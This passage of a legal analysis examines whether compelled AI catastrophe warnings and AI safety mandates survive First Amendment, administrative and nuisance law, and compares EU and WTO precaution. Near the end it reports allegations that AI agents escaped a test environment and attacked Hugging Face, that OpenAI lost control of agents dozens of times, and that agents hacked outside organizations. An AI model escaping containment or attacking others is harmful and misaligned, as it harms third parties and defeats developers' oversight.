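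NetChoice sued in October over AB 56, California's social media warning law, arguing that the state can't make companies "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (*NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, Law360). It sued New York on November 13. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the California label a subjective government opinion (*The Right Not to Speak*, 2026).

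In the New York suit, NetChoice relies on a ruling it won in Colorado. Colorado's law required platforms with more than 100,000 users in the state to inform minors about the effects of social media on the developing brain and on mental and physical health. A platform could either design its own notice under state standards or show minors a pop-up after an hour's use in a day or late at night, repeated every half hour. Either way, the information had to be based on peer-reviewed articles or a collection of sources approved under the law.

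Judge William Martínez suspended the requirement in November 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). He held that the notices weren't commercial speech, because they made companies "opine" on a matter of social, political and scientific concern, so he applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people about the risks, but thought the state could have encouraged voluntary notices or informed minors itself. Companies could choose their own words, but he found that this didn't help the state because the law still made them speak.

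Judge Martínez never decided whether the evidence of harm was in dispute. He quoted a definition under which a statement is uncontroversial only if it is "not subject to good-faith scientific or evidentiary dispute", but that definition matters only for commercial speech. Colorado's requirement of peer-reviewed support therefore did not help save the law. An AI developer could win the same way without calling any scientists who doubt the risk.

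One reason the judge gave for not treating the notices as commercial speech was that the platforms had no economic motive to give them, since they might drive users away. That reasoning would exclude almost any warning, including cigarette labels, because sellers have no economic motive to print warnings. His better reason was that the notices concerned social media in general and not a particular product. A warning would avoid that objection if it were about a named AI model rather than "advanced AI".

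Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and neighboring states. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia supported Colorado, arguing that the law would survive even strict scrutiny (Curley (2026), in *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups replied that the required message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost (2026), *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*). Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation (2026), *NetChoice v. Weiser*), so the Tenth Circuit did not rule on the states' argument.

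In March 2024, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Fifth Circuit considered a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to display health warnings. The court treated the warnings as commercial speech, because the sites were selling something, but still rejected them. It reasoned, much as the Ninth Circuit had about glyphosate, that making sellers warn of "a potential risk never confirmed by any regulatory body" does not directly advance the government's interest. An AI warning would face the same objection until a public authority had confirmed the risk.

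### What foreign authorities advise about food

In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring a warning on food and drink containing any of 44 listed ingredients. The label would tell shoppers that the product contains something "not recommended for human consumption" by regulators in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or the European Union. The requirement would apply to labels developed from January 1, 2027. It lapses for any ingredient that federal regulators have found safe.

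The American Beverage Association and other industry groups sued, arguing that the label was false because none of the four jurisdictions puts the listed ingredients in a category called "not recommended for human consumption".

Judge Alan Albright suspended the requirement on February 11, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026)). He thought strict scrutiny probably applied, because companies had to print Texas's wording exactly, and Texas had made little effort to pass that test. He also found the label too controversial for the Zauderer test, without explaining why. He thought it would fail the Central Hudson test too, because although Texas had a substantial interest in its residents' health, it could have run its own advertising campaign and hadn't shown that this would be ineffective.

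The judge declined to decide whether the label was false, and wrote that he was not persuaded at that stage that it was false or misleading. So a government can lose even when the judge does not find its statement untrue. Attributing the claim to someone else didn't help, just as citing IARC in its glyphosate warnings didn't help California.

Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where the parties were still filing briefs in August. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief against the law, Texas admits that an ingredient can be on its list because one foreign authority has shown "agnosticism, indifference, or inaction" about it. This is a serious weakness, because few shoppers would guess that "not recommended" can mean that a Canadian regulator has never taken a position.

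Texas relies on the Fifth Circuit's 2024 definition of a controversy in the cigarette case. Washington Legal Foundation says that definition relied on an earlier ruling about social media companies, which the Supreme Court set aside a few months after the cigarette decision. The foundation wants the judges to call a warning controversial whenever the government is trying to change what people buy, as Texas is when it hopes shoppers will "think twice". Under that rule, hardly any health warning would qualify for the Zauderer test. But one panel of the court normally has to follow another's published decision, so the 2024 definition will probably survive unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

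### Four wordings for an AI warning

Suppose a state required every large frontier developer to show customers a one- or two-sentence warning when they sign up for a model. A developer sues before the law takes effect and asks for a preliminary injunction. The analysis below is based on earlier court decisions, and the chances in the table are rough judgments.

| Wording | Ninth Circuit | Fifth Circuit |
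|---|---|---|
| "This AI model may cause catastrophic harm." | Very poor | Very poor |
| "Some experts fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Others disagree." | Poor | Poor, but better than in the Ninth |
| "We rated this model 'High' for biological risk under our own safety framework." | About even | Better than even |
| "State law requires us to assess this model's catastrophic risks. Our assessment is at this address." | Good | Good |

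#### "This AI model may cause catastrophic harm"

The developer would first point out that expert estimates range from almost zero to almost certain, and argue that a claim so disputed can't be uncontroversial. It could add that many worried experts are talking about future systems. If most specialists doubt that the model on sale could escape human control, the evidence on that point favors the company, as it did with glyphosate. Adding "may" to the warning wouldn't solve the problem, since the Ninth Circuit rejected a glyphosate warning that mentioned only "your potential risk".

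The state's best defense is to define the harm narrowly. SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at about 50 deaths, and the median expert in the 2026 forecasting survey thought an AI-driven event of roughly that size was more likely than not by 2050. The state could also cite developers' own statements that they couldn't rule out a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. But customers won't know the legal definition, and many would picture the end of humanity. A court that considers the impression a warning leaves would ask whether the state can support a warning of human extinction.

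The warning would also be hard to defend under the Central Hudson test. A smoker who heeds a warning protects her own lungs, but a customer who cancels a chatbot subscription does almost nothing to stop a stranger from using the model to design a virus. The state would have to show that warnings lead developers to build safer models, perhaps by influencing hospitals and banks, and nobody has tested whether they do.

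#### "Some experts fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Others disagree."

This wording is easier to defend as true because it reports a disagreement that clearly exists. LeCun and Bengio could both accept it. It also avoids one fault of California's last glyphosate warning, which the judges thought made a lopsided debate look even. AI experts are divided, so the phrase "some experts" wouldn't much exaggerate the support for the worried side.

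The developer can answer that the state concedes the case by saying on the label that experts disagree. The Ninth Circuit held that the glyphosate warning would be controversial even if it were purely factual, because scientists had not resolved the underlying question. A warning that the question is unresolved fits that holding. A judge might also ask why a state would interrupt customers to tell them that experts disagree unless it wanted them to worry.

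The Fifth Circuit's definition leaves slightly more room because it depends on whether the truth of the statement is settled, and it is settled that experts disagree. Texas could make a similar argument about what foreign authorities recommend, so its food label appeal may show whether the judges will look at the literal statement or the dispute behind it. Even if they look at the literal statement, AI regulation could count as a "live, contentious political dispute", which the definition also excludes. If the warning did not qualify for the Zauderer test for either reason, the state would have to justify it under a stricter one and would face the same difficulty about what customers could do with the information.

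#### "We rated this model 'High' for biological risk under our own safety framework"

Expert disagreement matters much less here, because a skeptic who thinks the rating absurd can still agree that the company gave it. The statement concerns a particular product, and the company chose the scale, ran the tests and reached the conclusion. It is closer to a company's report of its own emissions, which the Ninth Circuit allowed in November 2026, than to a state's opinion about AI.

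The developer would reply that a rating is a judgment, and that the same court blocked climate risk reports because they compelled judgments. The Fifth Circuit's January 2024 decision in *Book People v. Wong* would also help the developer. Texas had ordered booksellers to rate the sexual content of books they sold to schools, and the judges held that the ratings were neither factual nor uncontroversial, because the sellers had to weigh many factors against community standards.

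The outcome would probably depend on whether the state requires the company to create a rating or only to repeat one. Booksellers had to apply the state's standard to books they had not chosen to rate. A law limited to ratings that a developer has already published under its own framework would be much safer, especially in the Fifth Circuit. In the Ninth Circuit, a judge could still object that the company wrote the rating for specialists and that ordinary customers would read "High" as an admission that the product is dangerous.

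Under the safer version, a developer would have to show its rating to every customer, which would give it a reason to raise its thresholds, choose gentler names for its levels or stop publishing ratings. Customers also couldn't compare companies' ratings, because each company uses its own scale.

#### "State law requires us to assess this model's catastrophic risks. Our assessment is at this address."

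Every part of this notice is easy to check, since it states only that a law exists and where to find a document. It resembles Berkeley's phone notice, which mentioned a federal rule and referred customers to the manual. Berkeley lost only after the FCC objected, and no federal agency has comparable authority over AI models. The AI notice works only if the state already requires an assessment, as SB 53 does.

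The strongest objection is to the words "catastrophic risks". Customers may assume that a state wouldn't order an assessment unless the danger was real. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues, and "catastrophic risks" is the state's category. Using "safety assessment" instead would weaken the objection but give customers less information.

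The developer could also challenge SB 53's requirement that companies publish the risk assessment summaries the notice links to. If a court struck down that requirement, the notice would have nothing to link to. If the requirement stands, the notice should survive in both circuits.

The warning's size and frequency would still matter. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit rejected San Francisco's health warning on advertisements for sugary drinks, which took up 20 percent of each advertisement although the city's own evidence suggested that 10 percent would be enough. A single line at sign-up would be much easier to defend than a pop-up every half hour. It would also be easy to ignore, and most people who skip the terms of service won't read a technical report either.

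### What a state can say for itself

The First Amendment doesn't stop a government from stating its own views. California could tell every resident that AI might kill them, even if LeCun disagrees. NetChoice, a tech industry group, accepted this principle when it told the Tenth Circuit that Colorado "can deliver its own message" about social media but can't make websites repeat it (MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026)).

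Colorado argued that its own publicity was no substitute for a notice that young people see while using the product. That seems like common sense, since someone who has been scrolling for an hour is looking at the platform, not a state education website. But Judge Martínez noted that the state had offered no evidence that compelled notices would work better, and he doubted that a modest advantage would satisfy strict scrutiny.

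A state could collect that evidence by running an advertising campaign about AI risk, surveying people before and after, and comparing the results with a trial in which volunteers see a notice inside a chatbot. If the campaign reached almost nobody, the state could answer Judge Albright's point that Texas hadn't shown a campaign would fail. That answer would help only under the stricter tests, and it wouldn't make a disputed warning uncontroversial.

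A state that publishes its own warning instead of requiring companies to carry one loses less with AI than with weedkiller. The buyer of a weedkiller decides whether to spray it, but the people best placed to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe are legislators, insurers, large business customers and the developers' own staff. A state report could reach them, as the Surgeon General's report on smoking did in 1964, before any cigarette pack carried a warning.

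The state could publish a table of every developer's ratings and explain plainly how the scales differ, without requiring companies to print any of it. It could also put its own notices on the chatbots it buys for schools and offices. To report anything new about a particular model, though, it would usually need test results that only the developer has. It could ask for them, pay for its own tests, or make developers hand them over, but the last option would raise the objection to compelled reports again.

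## Safety mandates: who must prove the danger before a developer can be ordered to act

A state that can't make developers repeat a disputed warning can still order them to test their models, protect the weights from theft or hold back a dangerous release, usually without facing a free-speech challenge. Expert disagreement can still matter, but how much depends on who gives the order. If a legislature does so by statute, challengers have to show the law is irrational. An agency has to support its rule with evidence, and a private group that wants a judge to stop a company has to prove its case.

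### Legislatures can choose between experts

Under rational-basis review, the lenient test for laws that regulate conduct, a legislature doesn't have to hold hearings or commission studies. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court wrote that a law can be based on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data."

In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a fine on Henning Jacobson, who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He had offered to prove that some doctors considered vaccination useless or dangerous, but the justices held that legislators may choose between opposing medical theories. In 1981 the Court reviewed Minnesota's ban on selling milk in throwaway plastic jugs. A trial judge had heard conflicting evidence and concluded that the ban would not achieve its environmental aims, but the Court upheld it because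 the question was "at least debatable".

Under this test, disagreement among experts helps the government. If a company called Yann LeCun to testify that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced, his testimony could defeat a warning label, but against a safety mandate it would prove only that the question is debatable, and the state could call Yoshua Bengio to rebut it.

The Supreme Court has given legislatures some of this freedom even when a law restricts a constitutional right. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) it upheld, by five votes to four, a federal ban on one method of second-trimester abortion. Doctors disagreed about whether the method was sometimes the safest. In 2000 the Court had treated the same disagreement as a reason to strike down a Nebraska ban that made no exception for the woman's health. In 2007 Justice Anthony Kennedy instead wrote that legislatures have "wide discretion"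 in areas of "medical and scientific uncertainty".

The evidence was more one-sided than the word "uncertainty" suggests. In her dissent, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that nine professional associations had told Congress the method had safety advantages and that no comparable medical group supported the ban. After full trials, the lower courts had rejected Congress's findings as unreasonable. Kennedy conceded that some of the findings were wrong and declined to defer to them uncritically, but the agreement of some doctors with Congress was enough for the majority to uphold the ban. The majority left doctors and patients to bring narrower challenges over particular medical conditions.

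The Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, but it quoted Kennedy's phrase again in 2025 when it upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for transgender minors.

Developers have no established right to release an untested model, so a law like SB 1047 would probably have been easier to defend than the abortion ban. Expert disagreement would not have invalidated SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk", but in any enforcement case, skeptics could have testified about whether the model was that dangerous. A duty to keep a working shutdown switch, or to run a specified test before release, would not raise that question.

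### Agencies have to find a significant risk

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and often those powers apply only when a danger exists. The leading case on what the agency must show concerns benzene, a chemical in gasoline that causes leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence that benzene caused leukemia at much higher exposures, but little evidence that it did so at 10 parts per million. OSHA relied on a policy of assuming that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and setting the limit as low as industry could manage.

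In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure. No opinion won a majority, but the main one, by Justice John Paul Stevens, held that OSHA must first find that "a significant risk of material health impairment exists" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2020). OSHA had also banned skin contact with liquids containing benzene. To justify that ban, it had to assume that small doses cause cancer and that enough benzene passes through the skin to matter. Stevens wrote that such assumptions can't replace a finding of risk.

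Stevens did not require a consensus, however. An agency can rely on "a body of reputable scientific thought" and err on the side of protecting people too much. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

Justice Lewis Powell added that if no known method can produce a reasonable number, an agency can rely on the weight of expert testimony and opinion instead. Chief Justice Warren Burger warned that "Perfect safety is a chimera", but he thought that an agency has wide discretion to judge which risks are significant once it has considered the facts, according to the summary in ELR's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. Justice William Rehnquist thought that Congress should have made the choice itself.

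An agency that regulated AI under a similar statute could cite plenty of reputable scientists, so skeptics alone wouldn't defeat its rule. It would have more trouble showing that the risk is significant, because expert estimates vary so widely. Powell's approach would suit AI best, since nobody has a reliable method for calculating the chance of a catastrophe, but no other justice joined his opinion.

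The finding can also take years. OSHA did not restore the limit of 1 part per million until 1987, after estimating how many deaths the lower limit would prevent.

Regulators can need less evidence of risk to make companies gather data than to impose limits. A U.S. Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court describes a dispute about dust in cottonseed oil mills. The medical experts unanimously recommended that mills monitor their workers' health, partly to collect data for an accurate estimate of the risk. In 1985 the government found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify limits on the dust. It required the medical monitoring anyway, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 1987. The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument that weak evidence is a reason to postpone limits but not rules that produce evidence.

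Judges are reluctant to second-guess an agency's scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would never leak into the environment, though it admitted that this was uncertain. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and the Court repeated the point in 2025 in a case about a railway in Utah. Because the Court deferred to an agency that had chosen to disregard a danger, the same deference would protect an agency that declared frontier AI safe.

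In 2024 *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, known as Chevron deference, but not their deference to its findings of fact. An agency could expect judges to defer to its finding that a model might help someone make a virus, but not to its view that an old statute about telecommunications or consumer products covers AI models. Opponents would probably challenge that view, much as the EPA relied on a reading of the statute when it dropped its climate finding without disputing the science. Congress could prevent this by naming frontier models in a statute and expressly leaving the judgment about risk to an agency, but it hasn't done so.

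### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of the suit. The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into better ones.

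The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms the health or property of a whole community, such as polluting a river.

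The plaintiffs try to get around the experts' disagreement by quoting the defendants' own warnings and agreeing with them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in a stock-market filing, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

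A plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements as evidence against it, and a company would find it awkward to call a skeptic as a witness to contradict its own chief executive. But these statements are forecasts, some more than ten years old, and even Amodei puts the chance of a bad outcome below 50%. Companies also list remote dangers in their stock-market filings to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. Meta has the least to explain, because the complaint quotes Mark Zuckerberg only as acknowledging concerns about safety and human control.

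Lawyers are cautious about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. One difficulty is that private parties can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. In an earlier privacy suit, Microsoft objected that the plaintiffs had named no harm they had personally suffered, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'*. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits seeking the freeze claim they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits' claim may be enough to let them sue.

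Proving the danger will be harder, because judges have traditionally refused to stop a nuisance before it happens unless the plaintiffs prove that the harm is very likely. Expert disagreement hurts plaintiffs as much as it hurt California in the glyphosate case.

Regulators can find some support in an old pollution case. In the early 1970s Reserve Mining dumped about 67,000 tons of rock waste a day into Lake Superior, the source of Duluth's drinking water. The waste contained fibers resembling asbestos, which causes cancer when people inhale it, but scientists disagreed about whether it was dangerous to swallow. A federal judge closed the plant in 1974, and an appeals court let it reopen two days later. In 1975 the appeals court wrote that it could not call harm "more likely than not", but it still ordered the company to stop the pollution within a reasonable time, as a precaution.

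A judge can act on a disputed danger, but the Reserve Mining judges chose a gradual fix over a shutdown. They were also applying a federal water law that covered pollution "endangering" people's health, while the nonprofits want an immediate freeze under a much more general statute.

A judge might also decide that the question belongs to elected officials. California courts can decline to decide unfair-competition claims that would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies can point out that California considered banning dangerous models in SB 1047 and settled for the disclosure duties in SB 53. The plaintiffs can reply that SB 53 does not authorize anyone to build an uncontrollable system. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled as of November 13.

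The state's lawyers have avoided this problem by suing over things that have already happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the same statute and also alleges a public nuisance. It concerns an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court can decide whether these things happened, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, without deciding whether AI might end humanity.

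Other states have also asked courts to restrict future AI models. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in November. Eight states sued in October for an order that would bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Experts don't agree on how to show that a model is aligned, so that request would bring the scientific dispute back into court.

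AI users in Florida and California have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A developer that slowed down because a statute or a court required it would have a much better defense against such a claim.

### Export controls and the missing finding

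The federal government has taken models off the market without publicly establishing a danger. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the government now runs a licensing system in practice. An executive order issued that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

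Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Congress exempted them from most of the procedures that other agencies must follow. The Commerce Department doesn't have to invite public comment, and a company generally can't ask a court to review the evidence, although it can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Expert disagreement therefore had almost no effect on the June order, because the department had published no finding for skeptics to dispute.

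An order like this is the quickest way to stop a model, but it is the hardest to check because outsiders can't tell whether officials had strong evidence or made a mistake. A government could use the same power against a company it disliked. The order also produced no public evidence that a legislature could use to write a lasting rule.

### When a safety rule becomes a speech case

A developer's best answer to a safety mandate may be to argue that it restricts speech, because the burden of proof would then shift to the government. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Games are speech, so the law had to pass strict scrutiny. The state relied on studies that linked violent games to aggression, but the main researcher had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons.

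California argued that legislators may choose between competing studies. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have deferred to the legislature because judges lack the expertise to decide which researchers are right. Four years earlier, in the abortion case, the Court had treated disagreement among doctors as a reason to uphold the law.

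Courts haven't settled whether an AI model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbot as speech. Developers can also argue that a model's code is speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that export controls on encryption software violated the First Amendment, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the controls before the court ruled. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code is speech but let Congress ban a DVD-copying program because of what the program did.

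If courts keep looking at what software does, rules about securing model weights, shutting models down or testing them for hacking ability should count as regulation of conduct. A rule that a chatbot must refuse to discuss certain viruses is more open to a free-speech challenge, because it depends on what the chatbot says. The freeze the nonprofits want is harder to classify. The companies could call it a ban on speech that doesn't exist yet, and the plaintiffs could reply that they are trying to stop hacking and loss of control.

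Even a speech restriction can survive on uncertain evidence if the danger concerns national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even advice about peaceful methods. The justices accepted the government's prediction that such advice would lead to violence, without demanding hard proof. A federal rule against models that help terrorists make weapons could draw on that case. A state would have a weaker claim to the same deference, because the justices relied on the federal government's responsibility for foreign affairs.

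### Precaution in Europe and at the WTO

The European Union follows the precautionary principle, which lets a government restrict a product when the evidence of a serious danger is incomplete. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer that farmers added to animal feed. Officials feared that it would breed resistant bacteria, although the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to people. The judges held that officials can't act on a purely hypothetical risk but don't have to wait for proof that it is real. Officials could also reject the committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of similar quality.

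The principle doesn't settle every dispute in favor of a ban. In 2023 the European Commission renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years.

The EU's rules on acrylamide show how a government can act on disputed science without requiring a warning label. The EU's food safety agency concluded in 2015, mostly from animal studies, that acrylamide in food may raise the risk of cancer. In 2017 the EU ordered food businesses to reduce the chemical. Companies that make French fries have to choose potatoes low in sugar, store them above 6°C and, where possible, fry them at no more than 175°C. If a product exceeds a benchmark, set at 500 micrograms per kilogram for ready-to-eat fries, the business has to review its methods. It doesn't have to tell customers that the food might cause cancer, so a free-speech challenge to a similar American rule would probably fail.

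The EU AI Act applies the same approach to advanced models, though it also requires documentation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer that considers its model harmless can ask the Commission for an exception but has to substantiate its arguments. In the United States, an agency would usually have to establish the danger before imposing such requirements.

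People can still argue about what a precautionary law covers. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organizations, and Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies. The act mainly governs models that companies place on the European market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

Trade law limits precaution because governments can use safety rules to keep out foreign goods. In the 1990s the United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require food safety measures to be based on a risk assessment. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the assessment doesn't have to reflect the majority view, and that a responsible government may act in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from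 qualified and respected sources". IARC's view of glyphosate would probably have met that standard, though it was not enough to uphold California's warning.

The EU still lost the case. Its general studies showed that hormones can cause cancer but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert had estimated that such meat would cause breast cancer in about one woman in a million, but the Appellate Body found that he had no specific studies to support the figure. The EU kept its ban, and in 1999 the United States responded with tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year.

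Those rules cover food, animals and plants, not software. But a government that applied the same standard to AI could side with Bengio against LeCun if it had evidence about the models it wanted to restrict.
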